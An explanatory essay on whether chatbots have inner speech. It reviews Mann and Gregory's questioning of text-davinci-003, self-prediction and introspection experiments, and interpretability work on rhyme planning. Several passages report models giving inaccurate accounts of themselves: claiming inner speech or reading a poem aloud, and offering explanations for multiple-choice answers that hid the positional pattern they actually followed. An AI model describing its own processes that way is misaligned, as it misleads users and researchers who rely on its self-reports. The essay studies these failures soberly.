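# Questions That Test Whether a Chatbot Thinks in Words Before It Answers

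## What inner speech is and how a question could reveal it

Inner speech is the silent talking to themselves that many people do, such as rehearsing a sentence before a phone call or repeating a shopping list on the way to the shop. Some questions seem hard to answer without it, such as whether "wood" and "could" rhyme. The spelling is little help because the endings look different, so people seem to sound out both words silently and compare how they end before answering.

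If the answer depends on that silent step, then the answer is evidence of the step, and one can ask the same question of something other than a person. The philosophers Stephen Mann and Daniel Gregory, in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?* (2024), put this question and others like it to a chatbot. Such a question is a probe, meaning one asked in the belief that answering it requires a particular inner process. What a probe can reveal depends first on what counts as inner speech.

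### Inner speech in people

Psychologists usually define inner speech by what it is like to have it. In *Inner Speech*, a review of the psychological research, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) define it as "the subjective experience of language in the absence of overt and audible articulation". They admit this is simplistic, since the experiences vary so much. Some inner speech has an accent and a pitch, and some has hardly any sound. In an Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry also titled *Inner Speech*, Fernyhough (2026) thinks it likely that some people have none, though he doubts that present methods could identify them.

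Philosophers give more emphasis to language and private access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes inner speech as a mental phenomenon that either occurs in a natural language, such as English, or represents the words of one. It is also often available to introspection, which gives each person a way of knowing about their own inner speech that nobody else has.

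People have long disputed how much language inner speech must retain to count as speech. In *Thinking and Speech*, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1934) traced inner speech to small children's habit of talking aloud to themselves while they are busy. On his account, this talk becomes silent as they grow older, and its structure changes too. People waiting for the B tram say "It's coming", or just "B", rather than "The B tram we are waiting for is coming", because everyone at the stop knows the subject. Someone talking to himself always knows the subject, so Vygotsky concluded that inner speech always drops it and keeps only the predicate. The sounds of words are reduced as well. He cites a study of twelve-year-olds who thought a French sentence about the beauty of the Swiss mountains as a row of initial letters, with a vague outline of hills behind it. At its most abbreviated, he held,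 inner speech is to a large extent "thinking in pure meanings".

Psychologists now call this condensed inner speech, while expanded inner speech keeps the sounds and the back-and-forth of a conversation. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe Fernyhough's model, in which people think in the condensed form by default and switch to the expanded one under stress or when a task is hard.

Vygotsky inferred this end point by following children's audible talk as it grew shorter and assuming the trend continued once the talk became silent. Not everyone accepts his conclusion. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, in *From Introspection to Essence*, argues that inner speech always has a component of sound, at least in adults with ordinary speech and hearing. The disagreement matters for the question of whether "wood" and "could" rhyme, because rhyme is a relation between sounds. Someone thinking in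 pure meanings would have to bring the sounds back to answer. A rhyme question could therefore reveal expanded inner speech at best, and a wrong answer would not rule out the condensed kind.

### A definition that a machine could meet

A definition of inner speech based on experience is awkward to apply to a chatbot, since one would first have to settle whether the chatbot has experiences. For their purposes, Mann and Gregory define inner speech without mentioning experience, as "internal representations with linguistic structure, generated by an agent and accessible to it". Each part of this definition matters, and some parts are less clear than they look.

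An internal representation is a state inside the system that stands for something, such as a state in the network that stands for the sound of "could". Words on a screen do not count because they are outside the system.

Linguistic structure is the hardest part of the definition, because a state can stand for a word without being built like one. Gregory raises the same difficulty about people in *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech*. Inner speech seems to consist of auditory images, and an image of the sound of speech may not be speech, just as an imagined roar is not a roar. One reply he describes is that a photograph of the Hollywood sign both depicts a word and has that word printed on it, so perhaps an auditory image can both depict speech and be speech. The difficulty is easier to see in a network, where a pattern of numbers may stand for "could" yet have no parts that combine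 as words do in a sentence. The definition also doesn't mention natural language, so a private code with its own grammar would satisfy it, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition excludes any innate mental language.

The words "generated by an agent" presumably exclude language that comes from outside the agent. A chatbot has to represent the user's question internally to process it, but that alone should not count as the chatbot talking to itself.

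Mann and Gregory do not spell out the remaining term, "accessible". It could mean that later steps of processing use the representation, or that the system can report it. These mostly occur together in people but may not in a machine.

### How a language model produces a reply

The chatbots discussed here are language models inside software that passes text to them and displays their output. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. Finally, the network scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The numbers inside the network during that run are called activations, and users don't see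 them.

The scores then become probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose that after the rhyme question only "Yes" and "No" are in the running, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of about 88%. At 0.5 it has 98%, and at 2 it has 73%. The software draws one token according to these probabilities. The same network can thus answer "Yes" on one try and "No" on the next with nothing inside it having changed, which makes any single answer a thin piece of evidence.

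The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, so the reply grows one token at a time. When the user writes a new message, the model works from the transcript, the visible conversation so far. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, suggest viewing this as a new instance of the model starting afresh at every turn. A model given the transcript of another model's conversation would continue it as though the conversation had been its own. The software often stores the activations for earlier tokens to save time, but these are determined by the text, so they don't give the model a second memory where it could keep something the text leaves out.

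Mann and Gregory compare a chatbot to a phone's autocomplete, except that it completes passages and not just words. The comparison fairly describes a chatbot's input and output, but it leaves open what the network computes to produce its probabilities. A network may have to compute a good deal to predict text well.

Work between the question and the answer can happen in three places. One is the visible text, where the model does the equivalent of a person thinking aloud. It may write out how "wood" ends and how "could" ends before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so its answer can draw on what it wrote. This writing has linguistic structure, and the model both generates it and has access to it, so it meets every part of Mann and Gregory's definition of inner speech except that it is not internal.

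A model may also write a reasoning trace, which is text it produces for itself before its answer and which the user often cannot see. Comșa and Shanahan give OpenAI's o-series, Google's Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples, and they liken the trace to an inner monologue. The model generates the trace one token at a time, just as it generates visible text. The trace comes close to meeting the definition of inner speech if being hidden from the user is enough to make it internal. Comșa and Shanahan use "internal" in roughly that sense and concede that the boundary between internal and external is unclear, even for humans.

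The remaining place for inner speech is the activations. When a model answers immediately, without any visible or hidden written working, whatever happens between question and answer must happen there. The model that Mann and Gregory questioned answered this way. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether anything in the activations counts as words.

### The argument behind every probe

Whatever the question, the reasoning runs as follows:

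1. Answering this question requires inner speech.
2. The system answers the question.
3. So the system has inner speech.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise, the necessity claim, is ambiguous. It could apply to anything that answers the question, which would make the argument work, but we would need a reason to believe such a general claim. Or it could apply only to human beings, which is much easier to believe but has no bearing on a machine.

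Mann and Gregory make both versions of the claim. In their abstract, they propose questions that plausibly "can only be answered if one first produces some inner speech". For rhyme, they describe a task that a human "would naturally approach by producing the words in inner speech". The second statement is weaker because it covers only humans, and only what they naturally do, which may not be what they have to do.

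Even if people need inner speech for a task, a machine may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Wade Munroe about mental arithmetic. Someone doing a long sum has to remember an intermediate number, say a six, and does so by silently reciting "six". Working memory is the short-term store that people use in the middle of a task, and according to Alan Baddeley's model, it can hold only sensory representations. The person therefore keeps the sound of the word and has to interpret it again when the number is needed. If so, inner speech is essential to the sum and not merely a help with it. But the argument rests on a limit of human working memory. A pocket calculator holds the six in a circuit and finishes the sum without any words. So even if Munroe is right about people, a correct total doesn't show that a machine used inner speech.

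The necessity claim can also be doubtful for people, when they can reach the right answer by a shortcut that skips the process being tested. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point out that people may judge a rhyme from spelling rather than sound. That is harder with "wood" and "could", which rhyme despite their different spellings, but a language model may have picked up the pairing from printed verse. A model may still have inner speech, but a right answer does not establish that it does until someone has defended the necessity claim for machines and ruled out the shortcuts.

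### Four claims of increasing strength

"It must have said something to itself first" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next:

1. The system computes something between the question and the answer.
2. It represents an intermediate result.
3. That result is in words.
4. The system can use those words and report them.

When a system is asked for 48 times 3 and immediately answers 144, the claim that it computed something in between is nearly trivial. Any network with several layers does this, even one that has memorized the answer, because each layer passes its numbers to the next.

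To represent an intermediate result, the system must also have an internal state that stands for 120, the product of 40 and 3, and the rest of the calculation must depend on that state. A system that had memorized the whole product would give the same answer without representing 120. With "wood" and "could", the intermediate result might be the sound that the two words share, and a correct "yes" likewise doesn't show whether the system represented that sound.

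Suppose it does represent 120. It may hold the number as a quantity or as the words "a hundred and twenty". Munroe's human calculator has the words, but a machine would answer 144 in either case. Mann and Gregory's definition requires linguistic structure, so detecting only a quantity does not establish inner speech. Vygotsky's account of human inner speech makes this distinction harder to draw, because the more sound and syntax inner speech loses, the less it differs from a meaning held without words. He insisted that it remains speech because the thought stays connected with the word, but it is hard to see how to test for that connection in a network.

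The strongest claim is that the system can both use silent words and report them. The system's calculation could depend on a state it cannot report, or the system could describe silent words that never occurred. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked a Gemini model to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it wrote the poem. The model said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They take this to be an imitation of what human writers say about themselves.

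They accept their other case as a minimal example of introspection. A Gemini model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from that sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. It was right in both of the examples they print, though they did not measure how often it would be. They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgment. But this falls well short of access to silent words, since the model relied on written text, and anyone who read the same sentence could have made the same guess.

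The review in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether a model has access to itself that an outside observer lacks. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan add that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. Song and colleagues compared models' statements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Both experiments test a model's knowledge of its own behaviour or probabilities, which it could have without inner speech.

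## The 2023 conversation with text-davinci-003

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2023, Mann and Gregory had posted a preprint of their conversation with text-davinci-003, a closely related model. They reached the model through Playground, an OpenAI web page that had fewer content filters than ChatGPT and let users change more settings. *Think*, a journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, published the article in 2024.

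Studying the model's software and data would have been a more direct way to look for inner speech, but OpenAI did not make these fully public, so the researchers questioned the model and judged its answers. They considered it extremely unlikely that any chatbot has inner speech, largely for reasons they credit to Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, and the conversation did not change their minds. They looked because any evidence of inner speech would have been so surprising.

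### Turing's imitation game as a model

Their method resembles the mathematician Alan Turing's imitation game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because answering the question by how people ordinarily use the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman whom he knows only as X and Y, then has to say which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

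Mann and Gregory describe a simpler version, in which a judge at a terminal talks to a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. They see its fairness as a great merit. People who meet only through a terminal credit each other with thought based solely on what they write, so it seems reasonable to credit a machine on similar evidence. They applied the same rule to inner speech, reasoning that if certain answers would justify attributing it to a person, they would also justify attributing it to the chatbot.

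However, Mann and Gregory left out the human player. In Turing's game, the baseline is how often the interrogator goes wrong when both players are human. Mann and Gregory had only the chatbot's answers and their own sense of what a person would have done, and they knew all along that they were talking to a machine.

### Asking the model outright

The conversation began with a question about whether text-davinci-003 had inner speech. The model answered, "Yes, I do have inner speech", and described this as "composed of abstractions and logical thoughts". Asked for the last thing it had said to itself, it gave the sentence "What is the best way to solve this problem?" It also claimed to rehearse things in its mind before saying them "out loud".

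Mann and Gregory found the claim striking. They noted that the description fits Vygotsky's idea of inner speech reduced to meanings, and that psychologists often attribute problem solving and rehearsal to inner speech in people. But they called these answers testimony and relied on later tasks for better evidence.

The model's testimony is very weak evidence that it had inner speech. Nobody had given it a problem to solve at that point, though its previous answer had mentioned solving complex problems. It also had no voice and couldn't say anything out loud. More importantly, it had learned from text by people, who describe their inner speech in much the same terms. A model that continues such text well would probably answer "yes" whether or not it had any inner speech.

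Some made-up numbers show how little a "yes" can then add. Suppose we start out giving inner speech a 1% chance. We expect a model to answer "yes" 90% of the time if it has inner speech and 80% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of inner speech after a "yes" is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 0.011

so it has risen from 1% to 1.1%. To learn more from the answer, we would need a reason to think that models without inner speech usually say "no".

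The set-up may also have encouraged a "yes". The transcript opens with the human asking who the AI is and the AI replying that OpenAI created it. Walter (2022) used Playground's ready-made chatbot settings to talk with the earlier model text-davinci-002, and the conversations in *A Case Report On The "A.I. Locked-In Problem"* open with the same two lines. The lines also appear in a Finxter blog transcript, *A Chat Conversation with OpenAI About Teaching, Programming, and Life*, after a description of the assistant as "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". So OpenAI's software probably supplied the opening exchange. Mann and Gregory don't print such a description, but if the software supplied it too, text-davinci-003 was continuing a script about a clever AI.

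Models in this role made many different claims about themselves. The assistant in the Finxter transcript claimed to be made of cells, and text-davinci-002 claimed to have played Neo in *The Matrix* after Walter told it that it was an actor. The claim to have inner speech is less absurd, but the model produced it in the same way.

Developers also train models further after they have learned from ordinary text, and this can change their answers to questions about themselves. OpenAI (2024) explains in its *Model Spec*, a document about how its models should behave, that it fine-tunes them on conversations to play the assistant. Training that rewards claims of an inner life makes such claims more likely, and training that rewards denials makes denials more likely, whether or not the model uses silent words. A "no" is therefore as weak evidence as a "yes", so GPT-5.1's denial that it stores a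 secret word also needs an independent check.

Researchers have begun to look for such checks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) acknowledges that models may make up claims about their mental states. He altered models' activations, then questioned the models about those states, and found that they can sometimes answer accurately. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) asked several models many questions about whether they were sentient, then ran the answers through classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones. It counts the results as evidence against sentience in those models.

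### Last words

Mann and Gregory next asked the model to give only the last word of the answer it would otherwise give. They presume a person would produce the beginning silently and say the end aloud. When they asked for the name of the first man on the moon, the model answered "Armstrong", even though they had mistyped "word" as "work" in the instruction. When they asked for the best thing about being an AI assistant, it answered "Assistance", and when they repeated the question, "Helping". They then asked the question without the restriction, and the model wrote three sentences, the last ending in "service".

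Mann and Gregory think the three words are similar enough that it would not be unreasonable to suppose the model had silently produced the beginnings of its short answers. But "Assistance" and "Helping" were already in the transcript when the model wrote its long answer, which starts by mentioning "assistance and help". The short answers may have shaped the long one. They could have ruled this out by asking for the long answer in a new conversation.

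The model then failed on two pieces of verse. Asked for the last word of the second line of Gerard Manley Hopkins's poem "The Windhover", it answered "Hover" instead of "riding". For the second line of "Jingle Bells", it answered "Bells" instead of "sleigh". A person would probably find the word by silently reciting the lines. Both wrong answers are the ends of titles, so Mann and Gregory speculate that the model silently produced "wind" before "hover" and "jingle" before "bells".

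This reading of the two mistakes is generous, since the model could have picked a prominent piece of the question without silently completing anything. The two questions also differ from the others. For "Jingle Bells", the model only had to give the last word of the line, with no instruction to hold back the rest of an answer. For "The Windhover", it had to give the last word of an answer that was itself about a last word. Like most people, a model that didn't know the poem would fail either way.

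Mann and Gregory take the model's account of its method as evidence against their own speculation. It claimed to have worked out the meaning of each question and given an accurate one-word response, which suggests to them that it merely chose words that stood out in the context. When they asked whether other words had been going through its mind, it said it had considered "multiple words and phrases". Both accounts are again testimony, and the second question strongly suggests its own answer. Such explanations can also be wrong about what produced an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which every example in a multiple-choice prompt listed the correct answer first. The models followed this pattern, but when asked to explain their choices, they generally gave other reasons.

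### Rhymes and questions about the study

On the rhyme questions, the model correctly answered that "dog" rhymes with "log" and "wood" with "could", but it denied that the invented word "vitabi" rhymes with "wasabi", or "lorten" with "shorten". Its reasons were incoherent. It claimed that the vowel sounds of "shorten" and "lorten" don't match and then gave both as "o", and it said that "lorten" ends in an "l" sound. Yet when Mann and Gregory asked for rhymes, it offered "sabi" for "vitabi" and "forten" for "lorten". They count both as successes, although their commentary mistakenly gives the words to be rhymed as "wasabi" and "shorten".

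They write that if a person had answered this way, we would probably conclude that the person used inner speech for the real words but didn't use it, or couldn't rely on it, for the invented ones. One could conclude the same about the model. But its explanations were so nonsensical that they find it hard to justify treating it like a human, and they think a judge in a Turing test would very likely have recognized it as a machine at this point.

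The choice of pairs makes even the correct answers hard to interpret. Every pair of real words in the set rhymes, so a model that output "yes" for familiar words and "no" for unfamiliar ones would have given the same four answers without representing any sounds. Readers may also pronounce an invented word differently, and someone who stresses "vitabi" on its first syllable could reasonably deny that it rhymes with "wasabi".

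Finally, Mann and Gregory asked the model about the study. It recommended a Turing test for finding out whether an AI assistant has inner speech, which they found remarkably close to their own method. The recommendation is unsurprising, since the Turing test is the most famous test of machine thought. When they asked what their experiment was for, the model answered that they were evaluating its capabilities as an assistant and its ability to "think and reason like a human", a phrase it had already used to describe the Turing test. They were surprised that it didn't mention inner speech after so many questions about it.

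### What Mann and Gregory concluded

Mann and Gregory conclude that they found "at best mixed evidence" of inner speech. They count the model's avowal and its performance on the last-word tasks as evidence for it, and the rhymes, which needed "a very charitable interpretation" to be compatible with inner speech, as evidence against. If the avowal counts for almost nothing, the only favourable evidence left is "Armstrong" and two plausible words about helping people.

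They then argue against the method itself. All of the answers make sense, they say, if the model is a very advanced form of autocomplete, which they think we know it is. Such a system has a good chance of passing any test that works through conversation, so we should be extremely reluctant to attribute inner speech to it on the basis of passing one. Turing could not have foreseen how much digitised text a machine would learn from, and in the 1950s people could only imagine such fluent conversation coming from something with a mind. Mann and Gregory therefore think it is probably a mistake to keep using Turing-style tests as a guide to artificial minds.

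Their results support part of this. If autocomplete would produce the same answers as inner speech, we can't tell from the answers which one produced them. But an autocomplete system could still have inner speech, so their doubt must rest on reasons they had before the conversation. One chat with one model can't settle the wider dispute over whether conversation can ever be a good guide to minds.

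### Weaknesses of the design

The article is eight pages long and is presented as an exploration, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standards of a large experiment. Still, its data consist of only five one-word answers from the last-word tasks and four verdicts from the rhyme questions, all from one model. Someone guessing by coin toss would have got both real rhyme pairs right a quarter of the time.

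The model might also have answered differently if asked again. Mann and Gregory say that their settings allowed its answers to vary, but they don't report the temperature. They print only one repeated question, about the best thing about being an assistant, and the answer changed. We can't tell whether the model would have rejected "shorten" and "lorten" nineteen times out of twenty or only half the time. They could have found out by asking each question repeatedly in fresh conversations.

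Asking everything in one conversation is also a problem, because the model rereads all of it before each reply. By the time the tasks began, the transcript already contained its claim to have inner speech and to rehearse its answers. A later "yes" about words going through its mind may just repeat that claim. Walter saw earlier answers strongly influence text-davinci-002. After it correctly called Justin Bieber a Canadian singer, songwriter and actor, it described Selena Gomez, Taylor Swift and Lady Gaga in exactly the same words. When he started over, it correctly called Gomez and Swift American.

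The printed transcript is also incomplete. Ellipses mark two cuts in the last-word tasks and two in the questions about the study, and the web version of Mann and Gregory's article omits the ellipses. The missing exchanges were part of the model's input when it gave its later answers, and readers cannot check whether they contained a clue. The blog post *My Dinner with ChatGPT* compares this problem to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people's body language.

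Finally, they didn't ask people any of the questions. They say what a person would presumably do, which is plausible for last words and rhymes, but a few dozen volunteers could have shown how people answer the harder questions and whether they report saying words silently as they answer.

Nobody can fix these problems by questioning the same model again, because OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. That was nearly three months before *Think* published the article online. OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement, and described it in *GPT-4 API general availability* as "trained similarly to text-davinci-003". It scheduled that model's shutdown for 28 September 2026.

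Apparently no one has published a rerun of the questions on models from 2025 or 2026. A rerun would need new questions, because the article prints the correct answers and later models may have learned from it. It would also need to stop the model from writing a reasoning trace before it answers, because the words between question and answer might otherwise be in the trace.

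## Asking for only the last word of an answer

Mann and Gregory asked for only the last word of an answer because a person would presumably say the rest silently. Nobody has written the answer yet, so it seems that anyone who complies has to compose the whole sentence to find its last word. The request looks like an especially good test for a language model, which normally writes all the earlier words of a sentence before the last one. If the model gets the last word right without writing the others, those words seem to have been somewhere in its activations.

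Whether a model silently composes the earlier words of an answer before giving the last one depends a great deal on the question. The 2023 conversation covered a fact, an opinion and lines of verse, and a model could answer each without first composing a sentence silently.

### Names, opinions and lines of verse

When the answer is a name, the model can retrieve it without composing a sentence. Text-davinci-003 answered "Armstrong" to the question about the first man on the moon, but it would probably have given the same answer if told to reply in one word, because the surname is both the usual short answer and the last word of the full name. Counting "Armstrong" as correct also assumes that the full answer would end with his name, but "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon" is a natural answer that ends with "moon".

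A better question would have an answer that people usually shorten to its first word. For example, Mao Zedong, who proclaimed the People's Republic of China in 1949, is usually called Mao. A model that replies "Mao" has probably just retrieved the short name, while "Zedong" suggests that it followed the instruction. But even "Zedong" requires the model to come up with only a two-word name, which is far shorter than a sentence.

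Opinion questions have the opposite problem, because almost any reply is plausible. An answer to "What is the best thing about being an AI assistant?" could end in "assistance", "helping", "people" or "service". The model only has to name a word closely associated with the topic, and nobody can call the reply wrong without knowing what the full answer would have been.

A question about the last word of a line of verse has a right answer, and verse is also where the necessity claim is most plausible for people. The easiest shortcut is to repeat a word from the title, as text-davinci-003 apparently did. That would give the right answer for the first line of "Mary Had a Little Lamb", so the test should use a line that doesn't end in a word from the title. A model may also have read discussions that list a poem's rhymes, in which case it could know how the lines end without knowing the rest of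 them.

The tester should also check, in a separate conversation, that the model can write out the whole poem. If it can write the line but can't name its last word, it evidently has the line stored in a form that it can recite only in writing. That would be much better evidence against silent recitation than the two failures in the 2023 conversation.

### Predicting an answer and then checking it

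When the question asks for an opinion, a tester can check the model's reply against the full answer it would have given. The tester first asks the model for some property of that answer, such as its last word, then asks the original question in a new conversation and compares the two. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) developed this into a systematic test, which they call self-prediction, in *Looking Inward*.

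In one example, they asked the model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". If the model answers "Fuji" when asked directly, the correct prediction is "u". They asked for a property of the answer because a model that had to predict the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and simply complete the sentence. They also didn't let the model write out any reasoning first.

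A correct prediction could still come from general knowledge, since many models would complete that sentence with "Fuji". Binder and colleagues therefore compared each model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. They trained one model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples, then tested both on sets of questions that had not appeared in the training. If the examples contain everything there is to know about the first model's answers, the second model should predict them just as well.

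Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. If only one model had shown this advantage, it might simply have been better at predicting. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after some 10,000 examples.

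These scores are averages over several properties, including the first three characters of an answer, its first three words, and whether a number was even. Before the training, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer to that type of question, and GPT-4o averaged 32.6%.

In another experiment, the researchers took GPT-4o after it had learned to predict its own answers and trained it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other questions, but included no new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

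Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with earlier layers working out "Fuji" and later layers taking its second letter, all within one forward pass. This comes closer to inner speech than anything in the 2023 conversation, because the model would need the word's spelling, not just the idea of the mountain, to find the second letter. But they inferred the mechanism from the model's behaviour and didn't look for "Fuji" in the activations.

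One result from Binder and colleagues suggests that such a simulation would differ from a person's silent sentence. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfectly calibrated model would then predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. Training reduced Llama's average calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points on one such task, even though the training examples contained only its most likely answers. They think the model may be simulating the whole range of its possible answers, whereas a person silently runs through just one sentence.

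Models also seem to simulate only a short stretch of their answer. They failed to beat the guesser when they had to predict the length of an answer, the main character of a story they would write, or whether a film review would be favourable. All of these depend on many words the model has yet to write. The last word of a long answer should be hard to predict for the same reason, though the experiments didn't include it.

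### Whether self-prediction is self-knowledge

A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, and this might explain its advantage. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to separate similarity from self-knowledge. They gave 21 open models the beginning of a text and two possible next words, and measured which word each model gave a higher probability. Then they asked each model which word was the better continuation. They did the same with pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical.

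Song and colleagues compared each model's stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. The most informative comparisons were between near-twins, models with the same design that differed only in the random numbers that training started from. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its statements should fit them better than they fit a near-twin's. The researchers found no such advantage. A model's statements fit the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they fit its own no better than would be expected from this similarity.

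The models judged grammar well above chance by either method, so they understood the questions. But the two methods often disagreed about particular sentences. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's statements and its probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's statements about a sentence are therefore a poor guide to how it would write one.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training. The two groups disagree about the advantage that appeared after training. Song and colleagues object that Binder's group didn't control for how similar the models were, and Llama and GPT-4o differ considerably. The obvious next step is to train one model to predict another that is nearly identical. If it did as well as the other model did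 at predicting itself, the advantage would come from what the two have in common. Song and colleagues also allow that larger, closed models might have given a positive result.

Even the original experiment found that models had no advantage in predicting some kinds of their own behaviour. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. Both beat the 50% expected from guessing, so both had learned something about Llama, but GPT-4o could learn it just as well from examples.

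Privileged self-knowledge is also different from inner speech. Two people who know "Jingle Bells" can each recite it silently and correctly predict how the other will say the second line ends. Both use inner speech, but neither can predict their own answer better than the other person can. Two nearly identical models could likewise predict each other's answers by silently producing the same words. So Song and colleagues' finding counts against models having special access to their own probabilities, but it leaves open whether they produce silent words.

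Newer work on introspection is often about whether models notice changes that researchers make to their activations, as in several of the 2026 studies that *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites. That bears on whether a model can report its internal states, but not directly on whether it knows how its next answer will end.

### A worked comparison for last words

Self-prediction can turn Mann and Gregory's opinion question into a proper test. Suppose we ask a model "What is the best thing about living by the sea?" in 100 separate conversations and note the last word of each full answer. In 100 more conversations, we ask the model for only the last word of the answer it would have given. Finally, we describe the task to a second model and ask it 100 times to guess the first model's last word. The numbers below are invented.

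| Last word | Full answers | One-word replies | Second model's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 34 | 30 | 25 |
| life | 26 | 14 | 8 |
| day | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| waves | 12 | 38 | 45 |
| peace | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| other words | 10 | 0 | 0 |

To measure the overlap, we take the smaller of the two counts for each word and add them up:

overlap = Σ min(*f*, *r*)

where *f* is the number of full answers that end in the word and *r* is the number of one-word replies that give it. For the model itself, this is 30 + 14 + 6 + 12 = 62. For the second model's guesses, it is 25 + 8 + 2 + 12 = 47.

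The first model's overlap is 62, but another model gets 47 by naming words that suit the seaside, so only the difference of 15 could reflect anything peculiar to the first model. Both models also overuse "waves", a vivid word for the topic that few full answers end in, and underuse "life" and "day", which are dull but common endings. We would expect this shared error if the one-word replies came largely from the salient-word shortcut.

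The result would be easier to interpret alongside a ceiling and a baseline. The first model's answers vary, so a second batch of 100 full answers wouldn't match the first batch exactly. If those two batches overlapped by 88, that would be a realistic ceiling. A model that replied "water" every time would score 34, which gives a baseline. Chance could easily move each overlap by five or six points, so a difference of 15 on one question is suggestive at best, and a tester would want to see it on dozens of questions.

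The second model should also get some examples of the first one's full answers, as in the experiment by Binder and colleagues. Otherwise the first model may do better only because its training taught it how its answers usually end. Even with this change, the comparison wouldn't show whether the first model silently ran through whole sentences or represented only the final word.

### When the last word comes first

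Poets often choose a rhyme first and then write a line that leads to it. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a language model can do this too. This conflicts with the assumption behind the last-word probe, which is that the end of a sentence is composed last.

Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity that represented "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to write word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model was much more likely to write a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it could end the line in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

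This evidence came from a few examples and a closed model, so outsiders couldn't repeat the work. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with a simpler method. They took the difference between a model's average activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and at the end of lines with another. They then added this difference, slightly enlarged, at a single token near the end of a new first line. The second line then tended to end in the other rhyme, in most models about as reliably as the model normally rhymed.

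The words before the rhyme changed as well. Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to rhyme with "wing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, so the model was already fitting the line to its new ending well before it reached the last word.

They found something similar in answers to questions, which is closer to what Mann and Gregory asked. By changing the activations at the end of a question, they could change the noun in the model's answer, and also whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before it. If the answer is "an elephant", the model has to write "an" before it gets to the noun. So a model may already represent the main word of its answer by the time it has read the question mark. If that word is also the last one, the model can give it at once,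 without first composing the rest of the sentence silently.

How far ahead models usually plan is less certain. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word also helps produce the words that prepare for it. By this standard, some models plan in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. In rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead unless researchers steer them. Experiments that rely on steering may therefore make planning look more common than it is. Maar and colleagues found some evidence of planning without steering. They took second lines that a model had written normally, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending. Every model they tested restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier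 words must have been leading towards it.

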